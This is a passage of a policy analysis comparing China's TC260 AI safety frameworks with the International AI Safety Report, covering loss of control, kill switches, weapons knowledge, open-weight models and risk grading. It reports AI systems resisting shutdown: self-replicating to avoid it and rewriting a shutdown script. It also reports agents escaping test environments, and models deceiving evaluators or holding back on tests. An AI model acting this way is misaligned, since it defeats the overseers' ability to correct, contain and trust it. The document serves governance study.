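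Official usage is just as broad. In Framework 2.0, TC260 uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for a threat to humanity's survival and, elsewhere, for weapons knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. According to the Straits Times, guidelines on AI agents issued by the CAC and other bodies in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which suggests that the term there refers to an agent malfunctioning in use. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for timely improvement of measures to prevent *shikong*. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on his speech by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the term alongside concerns about biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data.

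English-speaking researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control either. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe concerns ranging from present-day risks to existential ones, and from an AI system that quickly copies itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual loss of human influence. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* asks governments to agree on a clear, shared definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control. Framework 2.0 is therefore not unusual in lacking a definition. But the Safety Report did offer one in January 2025, and its most distinctive element, that there is no clear way to regain control, is absent from the passages on control in Framework 2.0.

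### The scientists' account and the Chinese one

The British government published the executive summary of the January 2025 report in Chinese, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences again sat on the advisory panel.

The full report lists the abilities that an AI system could use to undermine human control. They include planning and acting autonomously over long periods, deceiving and persuading people, working out what people think, evading oversight, attacking computer systems, copying itself and helping to build better AI. The list also includes situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and the setting it runs in.

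A system with all these abilities might still be harmless, so the scientists also had to explain why it would use them against its overseers. Someone could build it to do so. Otherwise, the main worry is misalignment, a tendency to use abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Misalignment can arise when the feedback used in training rewards slightly the wrong thing. For instance, if human graders reward answers that look correct, a model may learn to produce convincing answers instead of true ones. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. The scientists also discuss a passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until their supervision has little effect, even though no system resists them. People might do this because the systems are too complex to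 check or because competitors are doing the same.

The January 2025 report describes experts as deeply divided over how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, some think it likely, and others regard it as a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

Framework 2.0 matches this account in several ways. Both documents place the most serious form of loss of control in the future, include self-copying, and allow that the consequences could affect humanity as a whole. The principle also names value alignment, the remedy for misalignment in its technical sense. But most of these shared points were in Framework 1.0 or were widely discussed, and the description of the risk does not mention misalignment or any other reason why a more intelligent system would want power. It also omits deception, which the scientists considered important because a system that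 hides its intentions can pass safety tests and look obedient until it is too late to correct it.

TC260 left out evidence as well as explanation, even when Chinese researchers had produced the evidence. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) appeared nine months before Framework 2.0 and reported that AI models had already copied themselves, an ability that TC260 described as a future possibility. According to the technology news site eWeek, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran ten trials each with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The Meta model made a working copy of itself in 50 percent of the trials and the Alibaba model in 90 percent. The researchers had given the models software tools and told them to replicate, so the study does not show that they would do so unprompted.

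On likelihood, TC260 says only that it "does not exclude" (*bu paichu*, 不排除) the risk, which puts the probability above zero but doesn't indicate how high it is. The passage doesn't mention the disagreement among experts, which takes up much of the scientists' account. This is partly because TC260 had nearly thirty risks to describe, and officials writing guidance have less reason than a scientific panel to report who disagrees with whom. A drafter could have written TC260's sentence with or without reading the Safety Report, so the sentence is not evidence that anyone had read it.

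The leap also fits the scientists' views less closely than it appears. They thought loss of control would require more capable AI, and they disagreed about how soon that would arrive. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the IDAIS red lines, goes further in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. He describes a "loss-of-control transition" after which people no longer have a say in what happens, but says such transitions are not sharp. A regulator who expects a sudden jump might overlook a gradual change.

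Self-awareness is the only element in Framework 2.0 that is not in the scientists' list. The Chinese term, *ziwo yishi* (自我意识), ordinarily means consciousness of oneself. The scientists' argument does not depend on consciousness. A system that pursues a goal has reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it experiences anything, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Situational awareness is the nearest equivalent, and a charitable reader could take the quotation marks in the Chinese heading as a sign that TC260 meant something similar. The Fudan researchers credited their models' success partly to the models' perception of themselves and their situation.

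CAICT's report makes that charitable reading harder to extend to Chinese policy writing as a whole. It divides the frontier risks of models into "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness, and illustrates the second with AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. But two programs can switch to a more efficient code without being aware of anything. Self-awareness is also an impractical warning sign, because there is no accepted test for it in a machine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation, deception and efforts to avoid shutdown or correction, which investigators can look for in a system's behaviour.

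The reference to self-awareness dates from Framework 1.0. When TC260 revised the sentence after the Safety Report came out, it added a clause at the front but kept self-awareness, the element that fits the scientists' account least well. If the drafters had consulted the report while revising the sentence, they would more likely have replaced self-awareness with deception or misalignment.

### How seriously Chinese experts took the new principle

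Two Chinese experts read the principle as a major change. Jiang reports that one of them, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang wrote that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, with national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the bottom line. He added that TC260 had gone beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", roughly the struggle to influence what people believe.

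Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, interprets the principle in much the same way, saying it should guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control. In another passage, translated by Sheehan and Singer, he counts this among the most important updates because it brought existential risks into policy considerations. His examples of such risks are AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

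Commentaries like these usually accompany Chinese policy documents to explain and promote them, so neither man had much reason to downplay the change. The regulator's choice of these two is still informative, since it could have chosen experts who talked only about content and data. It also matters that when Hong praised Framework 2.0 for following international norms, he gave labels for AI-generated content as an example, but not loss of control.

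In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed building agreement on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". This wording is very close to that of the principle, which appeared two months earlier. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. If there was any borrowing in this case, the international group borrowed from Chinese policy.

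CAICT's ranking suggests that the risk has a lower priority in practice. In a report of 24 November 2025, the think tank proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Dangers that are severe, likely and already present in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are less severe but common. Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) get "medium-low" priority. CAICT rates their severity as very high, but their near-term likelihood and technological maturity as low. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

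CAICT's ranking largely follows from its method. Two of its three criteria lower the rank of any danger that has not yet arrived, so even human extinction could not rank high until the technology involved was nearly ready. This is sensible for a ministry deciding what to inspect this year, but it works badly for a risk that people may have to prepare for in advance, because there might be little time left once the risk scored high on maturity.

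Events in the summer of 2026 also weakened the support for the likelihood rating. The Straits Times reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it. Neither event was a loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, but in both, AI systems got past limits that people had set for them.

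CAICT's ranking contradicts Wang and Hong less than it first appears to, because they were interpreting the ultimate purpose of the CAC's framework, while CAICT was setting current priorities for a different part of the government. A state can hold that AI must never escape human control and still spend most of this year's money on data leaks. CAICT separates how bad an outcome would be from how likely it is, and in this respect its reasoning is closer to the Safety Report than Framework 2.0 is. CAICT's conclusion resembles the middle position among the international experts, though with less urgency.

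Other evidence is mixed. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference of July 2025 reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference of loss of control through AI that repeatedly improves itself. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during his visit. Senior people were therefore hearing the concern from both a Chinese and a foreign scientist in the weeks before Framework 2.0 came out. But Sheehan and Singer judge that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. They also suggest that Beijing has a political reason to care about control, because AI that escapes human control also escapes the Communist Party's control. Beijing would have that motive even without any scientific report.

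TC260 kept the principle and the appendix in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface mentions AI that improves itself. The concern about loss of control would have been less likely to last beyond one edition if the drafters had included it only for foreign readers.

### Whether a shutdown switch would work

Framework 2.0's most concrete response to loss of control is the emergency stop. A circuit breaker for AI would interrupt a system automatically when it crossed some boundary, as an electrical one cuts the current when it passes a set limit. "One-click control" suggests a command that a person gives. Geopolitechs calls the measures kill switches, although a control command could also restrict a system without turning it off.

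A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers can use a stop of this kind to cut off the agent's access when it starts deleting the wrong files, and an automatic limit can act faster than a person. Such accidents are much more common than rebellions. They are *shikong* in Li's first sense, in which a system does not do what people want while they still have command of it.

The switch is much less reliable against the danger TC260 itself describes. An AI system that has copied itself and acquired outside resources may be running on computers that the person at the switch does not control, so stopping the original would leave the copies running. The Fudan researchers report that their models could use self-replication to avoid shutdown and create a chain of copies. Open-weight models create a similar problem even when the model does not misbehave, since users run copies that the developer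 cannot shut down.

Timing is another difficulty. RAND warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, and it considers firewalls and malware detection necessary but possibly insufficient. It also finds that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident calls for an emergency response, and Framework 2.0's phrase "extreme situations" does not set one. An operator would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether strange behaviour justified stopping a system that a hospital or power grid depended on, and a wrong decision to stop could itself do great harm.

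Deception makes the decision even harder. A misaligned system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well until the switch could no longer stop it, or to persuade the operator that nothing was wrong. A stop button is therefore only part of an answer to the scientists' concern. People also need to find out what a system is inclined to do before it can resist, which is the purpose of alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities. TC260's request for regular testing is a step in that direction and would make the switch more effective.

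A switch does almost nothing against passive loss of control, because the people in charge have no wish to press it. The first entry in the appendix, on final human decision-making, fits this danger better, but a person can keep formal authority and still approve whatever the machine recommends. TC260 is concerned that dependence on AI could weaken people's capacity for independent learning, research and creativity, but according to Sheehan and Singer, it treats this as a social effect, not as a way of losing control.

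Someone also needs the legal power to order a stop when a developer refuses. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that a future AI law should include a "safety valve" allowing the State Council to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies. According to issue 24 of AI Safety in China, he set strict conditions for its use and cited leading AI scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligent systems. The CAC's notice on Framework 2.0 contains no such acknowledgement of scientists' warnings. Zhou's essay, however, is an academic proposal and has no official standing.

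Caixin's *专家：AI安全治理如何解决“一键关停”悖论* (July 2026) interviewed an expert named Clare about what its headline calls the paradox of one-click shutdown. Clare said that a perfectly harmless model is impossible, so people should learn from aviation safety and pay attention to how well the whole system repairs itself after an accident. Framework 2.0 contains one measure of this kind, version rollback, which means returning to an earlier and safer version of a model. Geopolitechs lists it among the framework's guidelines for research and development. However, a developer can't roll back copies of a model that are on other people's computers.

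## Weapons knowledge and open-weight models in Framework 2.0

In Framework 2.0, TC260 applies the phrase "loss of control" to weapons knowledge. The phrase is easiest to understand here in its arms control sense, in which controlling a technology means keeping it away from people who might misuse it.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report covers this danger at length, as well as the risks of open-weight models, which TC260 barely discussed in Framework 1.0. On both subjects, the report and Framework 2.0 can be compared by their reasoning as well as their topics.

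### From training data to weapons

TC260, which Jiang quotes at length, argues that developers train AI models on very broad collections of material, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it also serves civilian science and industry. Some systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents outside the model and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the answer can include material that the model never learned in training. TC260 warns that extremists or terrorists could use such a system to acquire know-how and eventually to design, make and use the weapons, "undermining existing control regimes". Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

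The main countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training data, which TC260 had already recommended in Framework 1.0. This does not address the retrieval part of the argument, because a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent can still summarise the method from a document that a search tool supplies. Developers would also have trouble deciding what to remove, because vaccine research requires much of the same knowledge as work on a weapon.

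Excluding dangerous knowledge does have an advantage for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers and train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone who downloads the weights can drop the filter and retrain the model to comply. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, because the user has to find the knowledge first. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

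The Safety Report focuses on how much help a model gives, which researchers call uplift. A typical uplift test compares how well people do with a model and the internet to how well others do with only the internet. The result can differ between novices and experts. A novice might need help to follow a known recipe, while an expert might use a model to make something more dangerous than existing agents.

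The scientists reported that new language models could write step-by-step instructions for making known pathogens and toxins. In most comparisons in one company's tests, evaluators preferred a model's plans to those written by people with doctorates. But the scientists were uncertain how much this would help novices in practice, since making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. Their evidence concerned biological and chemical attacks, while TC260 also included nuclear weapons and missiles.

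TC260's weapons passage contains no evidence of this kind. The weapons countermeasures that Sheehan and Singer and Tsinghua CISS pick out cover training data and how customers use AI, but not uplift tests. The closest TC260 comes is asking developers to test regularly for loss-of-control risk. TC260 uses the same phrase for weapons knowledge, so a developer could include questions about weapons, but the request does not mention novices, experts or a comparison with other sources of information.

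Chinese evaluators were already testing what non-experts could do with a model in cybersecurity. The November 2025 report by the think tank CAICT also includes tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. According to AI Safety in China, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. These figures do not measure uplift, because some of the same people might have found working code elsewhere. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, even though CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

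### Missiles and the source of the weapons passage

The most distinctive part of the passage is its list of weapons, which includes missiles but not radiological weapons and suggests a Chinese source. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the usual Western list and defines the danger by how far a model lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they can do. TC260's list matches the fields of China's own export controls, which by 2002 covered nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. TC260's mention of "control regimes" also fits that background.

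According to AI Safety in China's summary, the World Internet Conference report of November 2025 covered misuse in "CBRN and missile domains", which combines the Western and Chinese lists. Here too, the Chinese habit of including missiles probably spread to an international text.

Most of the other elements also have earlier Chinese sources. Framework 1.0 covered non-experts who might make weapons, and the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative warned that terrorists and extremists might misuse AI. Retrieval is a newer detail, but it was a standard feature of commercial chatbots by 2025. TC260 may have kept the subject partly because of the third IDAIS red line, but the committee had warned about biological and chemical weapons shortly before the scientists agreed on that red line. The passage is therefore at most a weak trace of the red lines, and it is not a trace of the Safety Report.

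Arms control officials may also have brought the concern into Chinese policy independently of AI scientists. A government white paper of 27 November 2025 called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" and cited a workshop that China had hosted jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI. AI Safety in China suggests that the difference may simply reflect a wish to publicise the workshop. Tsinghua CISS has since discussed the problem in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and then published a collection on terrorists and other non-state users of AI in March 2026.

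### The two open-weight risks

TC260's passages on open-weight models are a better test of the Safety Report's influence, because the committee wrote most of them after the January 2025 edition came out. Sheehan and Singer call them the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. TC260 usually writes "open-source", which strictly also covers a model's code and sometimes its training data, but the risks the committee describes come from the weights.

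The first risk is that downstream models inherit defects. Many companies save money by fine-tuning a published model, which means training it further for their own purpose. If the original has a hidden backdoor or readily follows malicious instructions, the products built on it may have the same fault. TC260 had already described this in Framework 1.0 as a danger of reusing foundation models, without singling out open weights, so the Safety Report can't be the source of the idea.

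The second risk is that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A criminal who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to write fraudulent messages or malware, for much less money than training one from scratch. Criminals were already selling such a chatbot, WormGPT, in 2023.

The countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It might help a company decide whether a published model is safe to build on, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from deliberately misusing the model. Measures against misuse would have to apply before release, such as a required test of how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards.

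The Safety Report similarly warned that open weights could make malicious use easier and perpetuate a model's flaws, while also helping researchers find and fix those flaws. This is the closest match between the two documents on either weapons knowledge or open-weight models. But software engineers had long known that a fault in shared open-source code spreads to every product that uses it, and that criminals adapt published tools. A cybersecurity committee would probably have thought of both risks without the report.

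The scientists' other two points are more distinctive. One is that nobody can undo a release. A developer can take the files off a website, but users keep their copies and can pass them on offline. The scientists noted that even a very large model would fit on a USB stick. The developer also cannot make everyone install a safety update.

Their other point concerns marginal risk, the extra risk that a release creates compared with what people could already do using closed models, other open models or older technology. Releasing a model that can explain how to make a poison adds little risk if three models that anyone can download already explain it equally well, but if no other model can, that ability is a strong reason to withhold the weights. Like the Safety Report, NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 study by the US government's telecommunications agency, had also used this idea to assess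 open-weight models.

Neither point appears in the two risks or the countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer describe. If TC260 had included both, along with the comparison to existing models, the passage would have been a fairly strong sign that its drafters had used foreign research on the subject.

### Whether China's lead makes the test stronger

Chinese companies had a lot to lose from a warning about open weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or overtaken foreign competitors in capability and adoption. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

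China's lead in open models could make the passage stronger evidence of influence, because a committee whose contributors included Alibaba and Huawei had reason to avoid the subject and may have raised it under outside pressure. But that lead also gave the drafters plenty of experience of their own. They wrote in the preface to Framework 2.0 that high-performing lightweight open models had made AI much easier to deploy. A flaw in Qwen or DeepSeek would also affect Chinese businesses first, and the CAC had reason to worry about models that people can run outside the online services it supervises.

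Because of the lead, the framework's mention of open-weight risk is only weak evidence that its drafters used the Safety Report. The omission of the concept of marginal risk is more informative, because the concept would have been useful to Chinese industry. A company could argue that its model was safe to publish because equally capable models were already available. Drafters who knew the report well and wanted to protect open releases would have had good reason to borrow that argument. Its absence is modest evidence against direct use of the report, although a short framework may have had no room for the idea.

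### Chinese policy on open weights in 2026

Chinese policy on open weights developed quickly in 2026, mostly through proposals. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open-source", a day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. In the same speech he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them.

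Legal scholars made more specific proposals. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes one that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's proposal, developers of basic models would only have to file with the regulator. Frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and their developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed banning the publication of weights that could be used to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Huang's proposal addresses weapons knowledge and open-weight models together, whereas TC260 treated them as separate risks in Framework 2.0, and it restricts release instead of relying only on controls over training data.

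At the May meeting, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern that nobody can recall published weights. Four months later, in Framework 3.0, TC260 warned that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open-source models and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. This warning is much closer to the Safety Report than anything about open weights in Framework 2.0. But Chinese scholars were already discussing the problem, so it is still only a possible trace. In the same item, TC260 also criticised closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards and users cannot adjust them.

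Framework 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models, according to a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in the interview that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies. Rules for users are more compatible with open release than a ban on publishing weights would be, though they are unlikely to stop a criminal abroad.

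The government was also considering restrictions on release and access. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that from June the Ministry of Commerce led talks with companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. By late October, China had introduced new AI export controls, which AI Safety in China judged were "not the end of open weight".

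Officials may have held back partly because they expect early warning of new dangers. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies, whose models are roughly six months ahead, to meet these dangers first, which would give Beijing time to stop a release. He thinks that a demonstration of AI helping to make a biological or chemical weapon could change officials' minds, but that they might choose better data filtering or refusals over a ban. A senior engineer at Zhipu made an argument from marginal risk to Cheung and Wang, though without using the term. The engineer said that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models.

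DeepSeek made the argument part of its policy on 3 December 2026. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, the company will require one approval to offer a model online and a separate one to publish its weights. Before publishing, it will compare the model with the strongest open model already available to download and with leading closed models. The comparison with closed models favors publication, because a closed model's owner can still block users or repair its safeguards. Each release can also raise the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk may add up to a large one.

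The separate approval responds to a real difference between the two ways of offering a model, since people who download the weights can run it without the provider's filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without those filters and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek's policy also refers to red-line categories from a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose staff had contributed to the international scientific documents. This link to the scientists' work is more visible than any in TC260's open-weight passages, but it appears in a company's voluntary policy, not a state rule.

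## Frontier capability evaluation and the grading of risk

The red-line categories in DeepSeek's policy belong to a method in which a developer tests a model for particular dangerous abilities and uses the results to decide what to do next. Scientists and a small group of mostly Western companies developed this method from 2023 onwards. In Framework 2.0, TC260 instead grades risk by how intelligent an AI system is, where people use it and on what scale. A model with dangerous abilities but hardly any users can therefore look alarming under the first method and fairly harmless under TC260's.

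### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The scientists' method starts with testing what a model can do. To find out whether it could carry out a cyberattack, for example, evaluators can build a copy of a company's network, give the model access to one computer on it and see how far it gets without help. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, points out in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that evaluators use such tests to look for abilities that developers hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable.

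Success at a dangerous task is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failure is much weaker evidence that it is safe. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools or that the model recognised the test and held back. TC260 later warned in Framework 3.0 of models that deceive their evaluators.

The developer decides before testing which results would be unacceptable, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model and expects a rival to release one next month will be tempted to decide afterwards that a bad result is tolerable. The developer also commits to a response, such as protecting the weights better against theft, limiting who can use the model or not releasing it. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, combines these steps in a sample framework for developers. Under this framework,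 the developer compares its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers, checks whether its safeguards are adequate for the measured risk, and then decides whether to proceed with development, release or use.

The IDAIS scientists proposed something similar at Venice in September 2024, with an extra margin of safety. They wanted early-warning thresholds set at levels of ability where a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below those levels would need only limited testing, while models above them would need much stronger assurance. Setting the thresholds below the red lines would give developers time to act before a model crossed one.

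By then, companies had made similar promises at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived in AGORA), they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Three Chinese firms signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. However, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that later published frontier safety policies, and none is Chinese, although the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

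TC260 probably knew of the scientists' work when it took a different approach. After Framework 1.0 came out, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on it for a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. Concordia AI reports that they quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from the Venice meeting. So at least some of the experts around the framework knew of the scientists' work well before TC260 revised the framework.

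### The five levels of Framework 2.0

In Framework 1.0, TC260 proposed classifying and grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. SESEC distinguishes this from Framework 2.0, in which TC260 grades the risks as well as the systems. One system can carry several risks of different sizes. For example, a program that reads X-rays for a hospital is unlikely to spread political rumours, but it could miss a tumour.

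Framework 2.0 uses three factors:

- Application scenario: where people use the system and for what. A mistake matters more in a power station than in a film recommendation.
- Level of intelligence: how capable the system is. A more capable system can usually do more without a person checking each step.
- Application scale: how widely people use the system. A fault in a popular product can harm many people at once.

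The result is one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Both SESEC and Sheehan and Singer list the three factors but give no weights or formula for combining them. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, so a health regulator and a financial regulator could combine the same factors differently.

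The names of the levels probably come from Chinese emergency management. China's 2007 Emergency Response Law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades, from "general" to "especially major". A week after Framework 2.0 was released, TC260 used a scale with the same top and bottom grades as the law for AI incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The five levels of Framework 2.0 look like the law's four grades with "low" added below them.

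The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative already included the idea of grading risk. Drafters who wanted a foreign model could have used the European Union's AI Act, which also sorts many uses of AI by risk. The scientific documents are therefore not needed to explain why the framework grades risk.

The level of intelligence is the factor closest to the scientists' approach, but it measures general ability, while a capability threshold concerns one particular ability. A specialised protein-design model, for example, might be unable to hold a conversation but still help someone make a toxin more dangerous. A regulator who judged the model by its general intelligence would probably give it a low score.

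TC260 also called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". The demand was not new, but grading makes it more urgent because judging a system's level of intelligence requires some kind of test. Geopolitechs lists evaluation systems among Framework 2.0's governance measures, along with grading by sector and shared risk databases. Neither Geopolitechs nor Sheehan and Singer mention a body that would run the tests or a result that would block a release.

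In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States, and that the science of measuring such risks was immature everywhere. They consider good evaluations critical if China wants to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation. If TC260 builds the assessment system, it will have to decide which abilities to test for. It could choose the dangerous ones, which would bring its approach closer to that of the scientists.

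### The draft standard on classification and grading

Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 called for drafters to turn the grading scheme into a national standard. A draft for public comment followed on 15 July 2026. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) gives the draft's full Chinese title, which refers to applications (*yingyong*, 应用). TC260 is therefore grading uses of AI, such as a bank's loan adviser, rather than the models they are built on.

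According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, task and intelligence. Tasks include generating content, supporting decisions and autonomous control. Task replaces scale, which was one of the three factors in Framework 2.0, but scale can still matter because a fault is more severe when it affects more people.

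The next step is to grade each risk by how likely it is and how severe its effects would be. The draft keeps five levels and, unlike the published accounts of Framework 2.0, includes a rule that an application's overall grade is the highest and strictest one that applies. An application with a low risk of leaking data and a major risk of injuring someone is therefore graded major overall. An appendix lists detailed risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Companies also have to reassess their applications over time.

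The International AI Safety Report discusses risk in terms of likelihood and severity, but safety engineers and insurers used both concepts long before AI risk was a concern. Their use in the Framework is therefore not evidence that it drew on the report.

The standard was still a draft when last recorded. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* lists it as in consultation until 13 September 2027, and China Briefing gives the same date and notes that the 14-month window is unusually long. The year may be a mistake, because Chinese rules normally require at least 60 days for comments on a national standard, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. If 2027 is right, TC260 is very unlikely to finish the standard before the end of that year.

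The finished standard will probably be voluntary, but China Briefing expects that regulators could later attach filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the higher grades. It also expects that state-owned companies may ask for conformity in their tenders before any law requires it. TC260 has also invited participants to draft separate documents on the security of AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

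China Briefing advises companies to plan a product's design, scope of deployment and human oversight around the risk grade they want. A regulator would hope for this with most products. For example, a company makes its AI loan adviser safer by requiring a human signature before it can approve a loan. But a company can also lower an application's grade by restricting its use while leaving a dangerous ability in the underlying model. Under a capability threshold, restricting use would not lower the grade, because the threshold applies to what the model is able to do.

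### Illustration: a highly capable model before release

The following case and its scores are invented. A company has finished training a model and keeps it on its own servers, where thirty of its engineers use it to write software. No customer has access to the model. In a test, it breaks into a well-defended copy of a corporate network without human help.

Suppose the company had set a written capability threshold before the test. Any model able to break into such a network would need much stronger protection against theft, and could not go on sale until its safeguards had withstood serious attempts to get around them. The model crossed that threshold, so the company would have to restrict access and delay the release, regardless of the number of users.

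Each of the three factors in Framework 2.0 can be scored from 1 to 5, to match the five levels. The model scores 5 for intelligence, 1 for scenario, since engineers are using it for routine programming inside one company, and 1 for scale. For comparison, a national bank runs a much weaker chatbot that advises millions of customers about their savings.

| | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Highest score |
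|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Bank chatbot | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 5 |

A regulator who averages the scores and rounds the result would call the unreleased model a moderate risk and the chatbot a major one. A regulator who takes the highest score would put both in the top level. The second method treats the model more cautiously, but it would also rank any sufficiently popular chatbot alongside a system that can break into corporate networks. Framework 2.0 could support either result, depending on how a sector's regulator combines the factors.

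The draft standard would not settle how to grade an unreleased model either. Its strictest-grade rule applies to likelihood and severity, so the grade depends on which risks the assessor considers. Misuse by customers is very unlikely because they have no access to the model. But someone could steal the weights, or the model could get out of its test environment, and an assessor who took these possibilities seriously might grade the risk as major or worse. It is also doubtful whether a model in a laboratory counts as an application.

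The results differ because a capability threshold concerns what a model could do if its safeguards failed, while the factors in Framework 2.0 mostly concern the harm its current use could cause. TC260's approach is more useful for the great majority of AI products. The bank's chatbot could give bad advice to millions of people without having any of the abilities that worry the IDAIS scientists, so it would fall below a capability threshold.

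However, grading risk by use works poorly before a release. A model can go from thirty users to thirty million in a day, and once a company has published the weights, it cannot reduce that number. Some dangers also don't depend on how many people use a model. For example, the British test that Kimi K3 got out of in August 2026 would have scored very low for scale.

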